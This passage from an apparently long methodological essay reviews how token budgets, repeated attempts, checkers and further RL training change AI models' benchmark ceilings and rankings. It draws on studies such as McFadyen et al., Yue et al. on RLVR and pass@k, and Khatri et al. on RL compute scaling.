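Some plateaus are also partly due to the rule for ending stuck runs. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 31.0% of runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and only 0.3% because they ran out of tokens. A higher token cap could not have helped the stuck runs, but a different prompt or a harness that made the model start afresh might have. On TerminalBench, 39% of the failed runs with feedback had used up their tokens, which is consistent with the steeper curves there.

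### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher than an older one because it solves tasks the older one never solves, solves the same tasks more consistently, or needs fewer tokens for them. McFadyen and colleagues distinguish these as gains in reach, reliability and efficiency. A task is within a model's reach if at least two of the model's runs solve it, so a single lucky success does not count. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on tasks within reach, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run needs.

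They then estimated how each quantity changed with release date, adjusting for task difficulty. The table gives the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty. I converted the efficiency estimates from logarithms to percentages.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
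| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

In the cure model, score(b) = pF(b), a model's ceiling is p, the share of tasks it can solve given enough budget. An efficiency advantage changes F, the speed at which a model gets through those tasks, so it fades as the budget grows. An advantage in reach changes p, and more tokens do not remove it. If a trailing model solves the same tasks as the leader but needs four times as many tokens, a larger budget should bring it level. More budget is much less likely to help if the leader solves tasks that the trailing model has failed in every run up to a large cap. The advantage between these generations was mostly in reach, although the estimates of reach hold only up to the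 caps the researchers used.

Reliability is harder to classify. It raises the score of a single run, but a less reliable model can make up much of the difference with repeated attempts.

The efficiency figures probably understate the newer models' progress, because these models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues looked only at tasks that every model could solve, they still found token savings on the four benchmarks where they had found them before. FrontierMath had only four such tasks, too few for the check.

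### Whether leads widen

If newer models gain more from compute than older ones, a small budget hides part of their lead. McFadyen and colleagues compared models' release dates with their scores at the cap using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the two orders agree for every pair of models and −1 when they disagree for every pair. τ was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.87 on both TerminalBench and FrontierMath, 0.73 on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.41 on SWE-Bench Pro. On HealthBench, the two were almost unrelated.

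The gain per tenfold increase in tokens, once a model has begun to solve tasks, shows whether newer models' lead grew with the token budget, which the score at the cap alone does not. The correlation between this gain and release date was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks and 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but only 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, 0.07 on Humanity's Last Exam and −0.07 on HealthBench. So newer models' lead tended to widen on three of the six benchmarks, though the evidence is weak for FrontierMath and TerminalBench. With six models, a correlation of 0.60 means that the newer model had the larger gain in 12 of the 15 pairs, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 14% of the time.

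AISI's work on cyber tasks suggests why this happens. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, the institute compared the fewest tokens any model used to succeed with the time a skilled person would need. A task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and it most reduces the scores of models that could have completed them. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

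The same effect appears in time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the horizon of one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the estimate for the current frontier rose from about 2 hours to 14. The gap between them grew from about 80 minutes to 10 hours, but the ratio rose only from 3 to 3.5, which is within rounding error. The trend fitted to the past year's models was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which is better evidence that the gap widens.

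The correlations that McFadyen and colleagues report still imply several crossings. On FrontierMath, τ between release date and the budget at which a model first passed 5% success was −0.33, so in 5 of the 15 pairs the newer model needed a larger budget to pass 5%. The newer model finished lower in only one pair. In at least four pairs, therefore, the newer model started behind and finished ahead. The same reasoning implies at least three crossings on TerminalBench and two on Humanity's Last Exam. These crossings may be trivial, because a model that has just passed 5% is not far ahead of one that has not, and one or two lucky runs could decide which passed first. But it is apparently not unusual for a newer model to need a larger budget to reach 5% and still finish higher.

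AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. The institute attributes the figure to forthcoming work and gives no method for it. Chance could account for some of it. If two models both solve a task half the time, the newer one will do worse over five runs each in about 38% of cases. A real effect of this size would still matter for ceilings, because the older model would be the better choice on many tasks despite its lower average.

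### Crossings at small budgets

Models swap ranks much more clearly as the budget changes in an experiment with budgets about a thousand times smaller. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson tested four open models at seven limits on answer length, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. Each model answered 2,017 questions from three benchmarks once at each limit, without tools, for a total of 56,476 answers. Answers cut off by the limit counted as wrong.

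On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, the order changed almost completely. The scores are percentages.

| Model | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3 70B | 62.4 | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 48.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 41.7 | 68.7 | 67.0 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 7.7 | 79.2 | 91.5 |

Qwen rose from a distant last place to second as the token limit increased. It writes out a long stretch of reasoning before it answers, so a test limited to 256 tokens would have made it look barely able to do school mathematics. The larger LLaMA model answers quickly, and its score levels off at 1,024 tokens. It may have lost some points to formatting errors, because a program accepted answers only in a prescribed form.

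The reversal between LLaMA-3.3 70B and GPT-OSS is well supported statistically. Guedes de Souza and Panisson used McNemar's test, which compares two models on the questions that only one of them answered correctly. LLaMA's lead at 256 tokens and GPT-OSS's lead over its nearest rival at 4,096 tokens were both very unlikely to be due to chance. At 512 tokens, just after the two curves crossed, the difference was not significant.

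They also claim significant reversals on the other two benchmarks, but their tests support these claims less well. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, LLaMA-3.3 70B led clearly from 256 to 1,024 tokens. GPT-OSS was ahead at 4,096 by 70.8% to 67.1%, which is not significant, so LLaMA-3.3 70B was the only model with an established lead. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. LLaMA-3 8B, the smallest model, came first at 512 tokens with 21.2%, a lead significant only at the 5% level. Guessing on every question would have scored about 25%, so this lead mostly shows which model finishes its answers soonest. LLaMA-3.3 70B took over at 1,024 tokens, and GPT-OSS later passed it by 51.0% to 50.0%, a difference of two questions.

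Cut-off answers distort some of the rankings even at the largest budget, 4,096 tokens, where Qwen ran out of room on 59.7% of the GPQA questions and LLaMA-3.3 70B on 0.5%. To correct for this, the researchers compared the models only on questions that all four had finished. Qwen then led on MATH-500 with 86.7%, so GPT-OSS had led there only because it finished more often. GPT-OSS stayed ahead of Qwen on GSM8K, by 95.9% to 93.2%, and on GPQA, by 85.9% to 64.8%. The corrected scores don't measure ceilings either, because questions that every model finishes are likely to be easier than the rest, and only 71 remained on GPQA. They do show that the token limit explains Qwen's deficit on MATH-500, whereas on GPQA its finished answers were also less accurate.

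The correction cannot fix the rankings at small budgets, because few questions there have four finished answers. I take the crossings at those budgets as real results about a short limit, but weak evidence about how agents compare at millions of tokens, where a few thousand tokens of preamble no longer matter.

### Answers that get worse with more tokens

Researchers call it overthinking when a model loses a right answer by continuing to reason. If it were common, a larger budget could lower a model's score, and the model might score best at an intermediate budget. Guedes de Souza and Panisson counted the questions that a model got right at one budget and wrong at a higher one. The share ranged from 3.6% for GPT-OSS on GSM8K to 25.8% for LLaMA-3 8B on GPQA. When they excluded answers that had been cut off, the 25.8% fell to 19.1%. Only 6 to 14% of the affected questions were shared by two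 or more models.

The researchers conclude that overthinking is a genuine failure of reasoning, but I doubt their design can show this. The token limit was a software setting that the prompts did not mention, so the models had no information about it. The researchers also set the models to choose the most probable token at every step, which should make the output repeatable. An answer that ended on its own after 400 tokens under a limit of 512 should therefore be identical under a limit of 1,024. Where it was not, small differences in how the providers ran the models are a more likely cause than additional reasoning. Of the 1,193 cases in which both answers were complete, 712 came from LLaMA-3 8B, the only model for which the researchers list three providers. But LLaMA-3.3 70B had a single provider and still produced 297 cases, so switching between providers cannot be the whole explanation.

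McFadyen and colleagues have better evidence because they could track a single run over time. When models on HealthBench abandoned good answers for worse ones, the additional tokens did harm the final answer.

### Credit for the best answer

The best-so-far curves in that study do not show this harm. In the condition without feedback, though, the model is not told which of its answers was best, and a user without an answer key would have to take the last one or choose among them. When McFadyen and colleagues graded runs by their first or last submission instead, scores fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench. SWE-Bench Pro was the exception, since models there tended to reach a right answer and keep it. A small trial suggested that another language model could pick the best submission often enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

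Best-so-far scoring favours long runs because they have time for more submissions. If each guess has an independent 5% chance of being right, the first guess scores 5%, but a run with 13 guesses scores 49%, even though the model is no better at the question. McFadyen and colleagues excluded the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam to prevent the crudest guessing. More submissions also give a faulty grader more chances to accept a wrong answer, but this was not a serious problem. In a check against two stronger models, the grader for Humanity's Last Exam wrongly accepted 1 of 2,186 incorrect submissions.

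Feedback adds a second advantage. A model that is told its answer is incorrect can rule out that answer and try another, and the run stops at the first success, before the model can replace the correct answer with a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting again added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback increased the gain by 2.2 to 4.0 points, but these differences were not statistically clear.

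Whether this inflates a ceiling depends on how the model is used. A programmer can run tests after every attempt, and so could obtain the results shown by a curve measured with feedback, but nobody has an answer key for a new medical question. In comparisons between models, the scoring rule tends to favor those that produce many different guesses and to hide it when a model abandons a right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, the older models gained more from resubmitting, apparently because the newer ones got more right the first time. Extra submissions can therefore narrow a lead on the same benchmark where longer runs widen it. The general results about longer runs held under all three scoring rules.

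### Runs that hit the cap

If a lower-ranked model used up its budget on most of the tasks it failed, its ceiling may be higher than its score. The capped score doesn't show how much higher, and two studies that gave such models larger budgets reached very different answers.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports tests that AI safety institutes and government offices from several countries ran together. The cybersecurity tests used two unnamed models, E and F, on two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, Cybench and Intercode. Model E often hit the token limit, especially on Cybench, where it solved only about a tenth of the tasks, but more tokens did not raise its success rate. Both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens.

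The run records show that the two models hit the cap at different rates because they failed in different ways. Seah and colleagues flagged a run as stagnant when the wording of two consecutive reasoning steps was more than 75% alike, which happened in 55.3% of Model E's runs and 3.6% of Model F's. Model E also repeated an identical command three or more times in a row in 28.9% of its runs. In one of those runs it tried to give up, and when the run continued, it tried again on the next turn in the same words. A tester who assumed that Model E was still making progress when it exhausted its budget would have been wrong. Model F tended to abandon hard tasks, which left much of its budget unused.

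The newer models in AISI's own tests solved additional capture-the-flag tasks at 10 million tokens and beyond, so the early plateau is specific to these two models in this harness.

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026), the other study, has a more mixed result. It asked agents to label millions of items, far too many to read one by one, so each agent had to build something that needed little compute, such as a small trained model or a program, to do the labelling. The agent had ten hours and 5 million tokens, with different kinds of token weighted by cost. Ten models attempted each of three tasks twice. The harness stopped 21 of the 60 runs when their tokens ran out, and eight of those 21 had not delivered the required file of answers.

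The researchers repeated all 21 runs without the cut-off but still told the agents the budget. The overall result barely changed. Before the repeats, 48 of the 60 runs fell below the range the same model achieved when it labelled a sample of items directly, and afterwards 47 did. Individual models' scores sometimes changed a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0.500, which is no better than chance on that scale, to 0.800 at telling human from machine-written text, and from 0.184 to 0.386 at extracting facts from product listings. At judging whether a product suits a search query, it gained only 0.074 and still scored about half of what it achieved by direct labelling.

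Using the benchmark's formula to combine the three tasks, I estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score rose from 0.06, second from the bottom, to about 0.36, above the 0.32 that GPT-5.6 Terra had scored under the cap. Sol's low rank reflected how it managed its budget much more than the quality of the solutions it could build. Four of the eight runs that delivered nothing were Sol's. In one of them, it noted that it should watch the budget, then launched a script that labelled thousands of samples one after another and soon used up the rest of the budget.

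These were fresh runs, not continuations, so luck accounts for an unknown part of each change. For example, Claude Opus 5's average on the text-detection task rose from 0.713 to 0.929, but this may not reflect a higher ceiling. Sonthalia and colleagues mention elsewhere that one of its runs had scored 0.925. If that was one of the original two, the other must have scored about 0.50, the score for delivering nothing. In that case, the average rose because the repeat replaced a missing file with a good one, and the quality of Opus's best solution hardly changed. Measuring the effect of the cap itself would require resuming the stopped runs from where they were.

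Stopping with budget left doesn't prove that a model has a low ceiling either. The other 39 runs ended because the agent declared the task complete. In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the lowest-ranked model, opened the input file and saw its first 49 lines and a notice that the output was truncated. The file had millions of items, but the model concluded that there were 49, labelled those and stopped with about 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens left. More tokens would not have helped, but an instruction to count the lines first might have.

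## Repeated attempts at the same task

A larger budget can allow new attempts at a task instead of a longer run. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over a benchmark's tasks, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Testers don't know p. They draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate

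pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n samples, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of k-sample sets that contain no right answer. With 2 right answers among 10 samples and k = 3, the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Using the observed success rate of 20% as p in 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 49%, and this shortcut underestimates on average.

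Suppose model A solves the same 60% of tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest, while model B solves each task on 10% of attempts.

| Attempts | A (%) | B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 60 | 41.0 |
| 8 | 60 | 57.0 |
| 9 | 60 | 61.3 |
| 50 | 60 | 99.5 |

With one attempt per task, model B scores 50 points lower than model A. B leads when both models get nine or more attempts, and with fifty it solves almost every task. A's score doesn't improve with more attempts because it solves and fails the same tasks each time.

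*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that, with unlimited attempts, pass@k approaches the share of tasks the model has any chance of solving. It proposes Cover@τ, the share of tasks that a model solves with a probability of at least τ. A model that always solves 60% of tasks and never solves the rest has a Cover@τ of 60% at every τ, while a model that solves every task 10% of the time has a Cover@τ of 100% up to τ = 10% and zero above that. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, and the weight shifts towards low success rates as k grows. At k = 256, 95% of the weight falls on success rates below 1.2%, so a model can score very well on pass@256 and still rarely solve a task on a single attempt.

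### Base models that overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known crossing of this kind. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model writes several answers to each training problem, a program checks them, and an update makes the correct ones more likely. In mathematics, the model before RLVR was a base model, which has learned only to continue text.

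The mathematics tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B, on six benchmarks from the school problems in GSM8K to the AIME 2024 competition. The study also included two models known for strong AIME results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, and pairs of models for programming and for problems that include images. For most curves, the researchers drew between 128 and 1,024 samples per problem.

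The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models they started from caught up and passed them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which has many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, training gave an initial lead of nearly 30 points, which also disappeared with more attempts. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the base model solved 23 of 30 AIME problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

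Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more often but adds no new ones. A longer training run on 2,000 mathematics problems supports this. The table gives that run's results on 821 separate test problems.

| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The last 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4, a decline that a tester who looked only at pass@1 would have missed.

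The crossing is less general than the paper's summary suggests. Yue and colleagues also trained the same base model with six RL algorithms and tested each result on three sets of problems. At 256 attempts, the trained model was still ahead in 10 of the 18 comparisons, including all six on MATH500. Most of the differences were under two points in either direction, too small to show that training had widened or narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. The loss of about 43 problems out of 821 after 450 steps is much better evidence of narrowing.

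### Answers reached by guessing

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would get the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on 64% of the problems. Like best-so-far scoring, pass@k gives full credit for such guesses because it requires only one right answer and doesn't check the reasoning.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They read the correct solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that looked easy to guess, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The base model's figure leaves out one ambiguous case.

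Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the same check on a far larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. A smaller language model judged each chain several times. The base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version, DAPO-32B, on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts.

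The two measures can differ widely at moderate k. If a model answers a problem correctly in 10 of 1,024 samples but only one of those has sound reasoning, its pass@64 on that problem is 48% and its CoT-Pass@64 is 6%. But even one sound solution brings both measures to 100% when k equals the number of samples. A gap in CoT-Pass@k between the trained and base models that remains at the largest k therefore suggests that the trained model produced sound solutions to some problems where the base model produced none.

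This is a serious objection to the AIME crossings, but it doesn't refute the whole claim. Passing a full set of program tests by luck is nearly impossible, and Yue and colleagues found crossings in programming too. Wen and colleagues tested one main pair of models and found much weaker effects outside the two AIME sets. The advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model solved most problems soundly within a few attempts, and there was no improvement on Minerva. Their judge also makes mistakes, and across a thousand attempts, one wrongly accepted chain of reasoning is enough to count a problem as solved. They tried to limit this by also reporting a strict version, in which every repeated judgment had to be favourable.

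### Why training can lose rare solutions

The way RLVR samples its training data explains much of the narrowing. GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the models that Yue and colleagues tested, scores each answer against the average of a group of answers to the same problem. If the whole group is wrong, no answer is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers has only a 7.7% chance of containing at least one right answer, and a group of 32 has about a 27% chance. Yue and colleagues found that larger groups improved pass@128, though the base model still eventually scored higher.

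Most of the training signal comes from problems the model already solves. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that updates on these problems cannot widen the range of problems the model can solve, since one success already counts in full when the number of attempts, k, is large. But the updates still sharpen the model's preferences, which can make its rare solutions to other problems rarer.

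A trained model can therefore fall behind at large k while still being able to solve every problem it could solve before. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@100 falls from 93% to 55%. Given 3,000 attempts, the trained model would still have a 95% chance of solving the second problem. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) interprets the published crossings as a redistribution of success across problems, not an absolute limit. It also cites work in which finer-grained rewards strengthened rare behaviours that a right-or-wrong reward had not.

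A different training programme might then widen the range. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, claims that prolonged training across varied domains does this. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* reports new patterns of reasoning and suggests that earlier experiments may have used a single domain and stopped too soon. It also acknowledges some loss in pass@k, so it is not a clear counterexample. It doesn't contradict the decline over 450 steps either, because that run reused the same 2,000 mathematics problems.

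For agents that use tools, the order can reverse. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports one category of tasks on which the base model scored 36.3% on a single attempt and the RL-trained model 33.5%. The trained model caught up at about four attempts and led by 4 points at 64. The paper concludes that training enabled the agent to solve problems that the base agent could not solve with any number of attempts. Sixty-four attempts cannot establish that, because a task with no success in 64 attempts may still have a success rate of 4 or 5%. But the result does show that a drop in pass@1 after RL training may come with an increase in the range of problems the model can solve, and that the mathematics results don't automatically apply to agents.

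### Reachable and realised answers

Even when a model's samples include the right answer, someone has to pick it out. In *Reachability Is Not Realization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) separately track whether each question is realised, meaning the model's default procedure answers it correctly, and whether it is reachable, meaning a stated search finds the right answer within K candidates. Reachability depends on the search and on K, so a question that the search fails to solve may still be solvable.

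One of their comparisons used the Qwen and DAPO pair that Wen and colleagues had studied. On 300 mathematics problems, training raised the default score from 55.0% to 69.7% but lowered the share reachable in 200 samples from 96.0% to 82.7%. Doubling the samples on half of the problems did not change the trained model's reachable share. In a second pair, based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training raised the default score by 12 points and cost two reachable questions, a negligible loss. In these and two further comparisons, the base model could already reach every answer that the trained model newly gave by default.

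Part of the improvement depended on the prompt format. When Li, Liu and colleagues gave a trained model the base model's prompt instead of its own, it kept only 41 to 50% of the newly realised answers. Some of the apparent gain in reasoning after RLVR may therefore reflect a better match between the model and the prompts used to test it.

The researchers also tested four versions of OLMo, an open model, on 150 mathematics problems with 64 samples each. The table compares the default answer, a majority vote among the samples, and a perfect checker that picks a correct answer whenever the samples include one.

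| OLMo version | Default (%) | Vote (%) | Perfect checker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12.7 | 2.7 | 74.0 |
| RLVR on mathematics | 25.3 | 30.0 | 60.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.0 | 65.3 | 82.0 |
| Fine-tuning and human feedback | 67.3 | 66.7 | 85.3 |

The base model scores 13 points higher than the RLVR version when a perfect checker selects the answer, but 27 points lower when a vote does, so its higher ceiling doesn't help someone who can only count votes. Both versions with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example solutions, improved on all three measures, so further training can increase reliability without reducing range. Yue and colleagues likewise found that distillation, or training on a stronger model's solutions, raised the whole pass@k curve.

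Models from different families can swap ranks in the same way. On 150 GSM8K questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 13.3% by default and Qwen2.5-14B scored 32.7%. With a vote among eight answers, Llama rose to 18.7% and Qwen stayed at 32.7%. With a perfect checker choosing among eight answers, Llama led with 44.7% to Qwen's 35.3%. That lead is only 14 questions, so the reversal could partly be luck. All these scores are also very low for GSM8K. A similar Llama model reached 67% in Guedes de Souza and Panisson's test, so the protocol probably lowered both models' scores.

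An experiment with layer routing shows the selection problem even more clearly. Language models pass text through a stack of layers, and layer routing changes which layers run without altering the model's weights. Several published methods use structured searches to find good routes. Li, Liu and colleagues compared these methods with random routes at the same budget, counting a success if any route produced the right answer. Random routes did at least as well in all 43 settings, after the researchers excluded three in which the output format broke down.

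Most of the gain disappeared without the answer key. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, using the key to choose among 200 random routes raised the score by 33.7 points. A learned router without the key raised it by 0.1 points, and a vote among 16 random routes lowered it by 2.0. With 32 candidates, five of six selection methods that didn't use the key typically did worse than the default answer, and the sixth recovered about 2% of the possible gain. One model reached 100% on ARC-Challenge with 200 random routes, but this is weak evidence of hidden ability because 200 random guesses at a four-option question would almost certainly include the right answer too.

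Some wrong answers can be corrected without selecting among repeated attempts. Li, Liu and colleagues studied questions on which a model ranked the correct option first when comparing the options but wrote down a wrong one. In six cases, they switched off a single block of the network, which repaired 68 to 92% of these failures and spoiled at most 12% of a separate set of correct answers. Such failures were common enough to study in only 27 of 284 combinations of model and task. They show that a low score can come from a fault in producing the answer. More attempts might reveal such a fault, and a change to the model could fix it.

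### The best of many noisy scores

The reachable score rises further if the candidates come from several models. In *The Capability Frontier*, a paper listed at the ICLR conference, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models ten attempts at every question in 16 benchmarks. They then estimated how well a perfect router would do if it sent each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly.

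A simple estimate takes the highest observed success rate on each question, and this is too high because the maximum favours lucky models. If all 21 models had a true success rate of 50% on a question, the best observed rate over ten attempts would average 79%, although the router could do no better than 50%. For normally distributed scores, Fowler and colleagues give the approximate size of the bias as

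σ × √(2 ln L / G)

where L is the number of models, G the number of attempts each makes and σ the standard deviation of a single attempt. Quadrupling the attempts halves the bias, while adding models increases it.

They correct for the bias in two ways. One is to calculate the estimate with different numbers of attempts and extrapolate to an unlimited number. This is somewhat risky with ten attempts, since their simulations needed about 50 before the bias followed a predictable curve. The other is to fit a statistical model in which each question has a difficulty and a topic, and each language model has an aptitude for each topic. The correction averaged only about 1.2%, though it cut the estimate on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench from 53.6% to 49.1%. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) addresses the same problem for Cover@τ. With raw frequencies, a single correct response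 is enough to credit a model with a 5% success rate, so luck can easily be mistaken for specialisation.

After the correction, the perfect router averaged 88.8%, compared with 82.4% for the best single model on each benchmark. The 82% in the paper's full title, *Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*, is the average reduction in errors under a much more generous setup, in which each of the 21 models makes ten attempts and a free, infallible judge picks a right answer if any of the 210 is right. The average score is then 95.2%, at about 55 times the cost. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which sells routing between models and so has an interest in large estimates of what routing could achieve.

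Correcting for noise does not remove lucky guesses, because the scoring rule counts them as successes. On the four-option science questions of GPQA Diamond, one attempt from each of the 21 models was enough for a perfect score, but 21 random guesses per question would have scored 99.8%. The results on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 are more informative. The best single model scored 40.8%, the perfect router 49.0%, and the 210 attempts with a perfect judge 74.2%.

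### When a checker makes the ceiling usable

How good a checker has to be depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a user keeps drawing answers and takes the first one that the checker accepts. If the checker accepts every right answer and also a share f of the wrong ones, the accepted answer is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

where p is again the success rate of one attempt.

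| Wrong answers accepted | p = 10% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% |
| 5% | 69% | 17% |
| 10% | 53% | 9% |

Model B from the start of this section, which solves every task 10% of the time, reaches 99.5% in fifty attempts only if the checker is perfect. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, B reaches 69%. If it accepts more than 7.4%, B never overtakes A's 60%, however many attempts it makes. The false acceptance rate has to be well below the model's success rate, which is hard to achieve when k is in the hundreds, because pass@k then depends on tasks the model rarely solves.

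Some tasks have reliable checkers. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and a thorough set of tests rejects most faulty programs. In capture-the-flag tasks, finding the hidden string proves success. On such tasks, a model that trails on one attempt but leads at fifty has a higher ceiling that people can use, if they can pay for fifty attempts and the failed ones do no harm. The comparison should still include the cost of the attempts, since the same tokens could be used for one long run instead of many short ones. It should also use a checker that the user will have in practice, because a benchmark's hidden tests are often more thorough than those in an ordinary software project.

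Medical and legal questions usually have no such checker, so a high pass@k means only that at least one of the samples is probably right. For these tasks, the score after a vote, or after another selection method the user can run, measures the ceiling better than pass@k.

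## Experiments with further training

Further training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Two models with the same potential can score very differently if one has been trained better, and running the weaker one for longer or more often may not close the gap. The highest score a model could reach with further training is expensive to measure because each data point requires more training.

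Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on measuring such curves. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning with automatic checking. Every 100 steps, they had the model answer 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each and recorded the average share of right answers, or pass rate. They then fitted the curve

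R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

This is the EdgeBench formula with training compute (C) in place of time and an added starting pass rate (R0). A is the ceiling, and B and Cmid affect only how fast the model approaches it. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, so A describes one training recipe applied to one model. Another recipe might give the same model a higher ceiling.

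### Choices that moved the ceiling

The researchers first changed one part of a baseline recipe at a time. Changing the arithmetic precision had one of the largest effects. In their setup, some processors generate answers while others update the weights. The two groups run slightly different software, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the updates depend on the ratio of these probabilities. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer reduced the mismatch and raised A from 0.52 to 0.61.

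The loss function, which turns rewards into weight updates, also had a large effect on A. Two newer functions, CISPO and GSPO, reached a much higher A than the commonly used DAPO. DAPO limits how far an update can raise a token's probability, and raising this limit increased A up to a point and then lowered it.

Khatri and colleagues found that other choices mainly affected speed. These included how the recipe normalises rewards and whether it reduces idle time by immediately sending new weights to the processors that generate answers.

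The line between ceiling and speed is less clear than in the paper's summary. The summary lists the selection of training problems among the choices that mainly affect speed, but in a separate experiment, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised A. According to the main text, A stayed about the same when weights were sent immediately, but according to an appendix, sending them immediately affects A.

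The researchers then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed one option at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The fitted ceilings now agreed to within 0.02, the margin of error they had estimated from three runs of the same recipe. Even returning to DAPO mostly slowed the training, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77.

Khatri and colleagues explain that an option can be redundant in a good recipe and still prevent instability in a worse one. The 32-bit arithmetic, for example, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model under ScaleRL but did help a larger model. The first experiments may also have misjudged some ceilings because many lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. By 4,000 hours, ScaleRL has made just 70% of its total gain according to its fitted curve, and a slower recipe would have made less. Under either explanation, a nine-point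 deficit can come from the training software, so it is weak evidence about the underlying model's potential.

### Slower recipes that ended higher

The table gives the fitted values for several long runs. The last column, calculated from the formula, shows the share of its total gain that each run had made by 16,000 GPU-hours. The standard run used a batch size of 768 and allowed about 14,000 tokens per answer.

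| Run | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B | A | Gain made by 16,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 97% |
| Batch size 512 | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 | 96% |
| Batch size 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 66% |
| Answers up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 66% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 90% |

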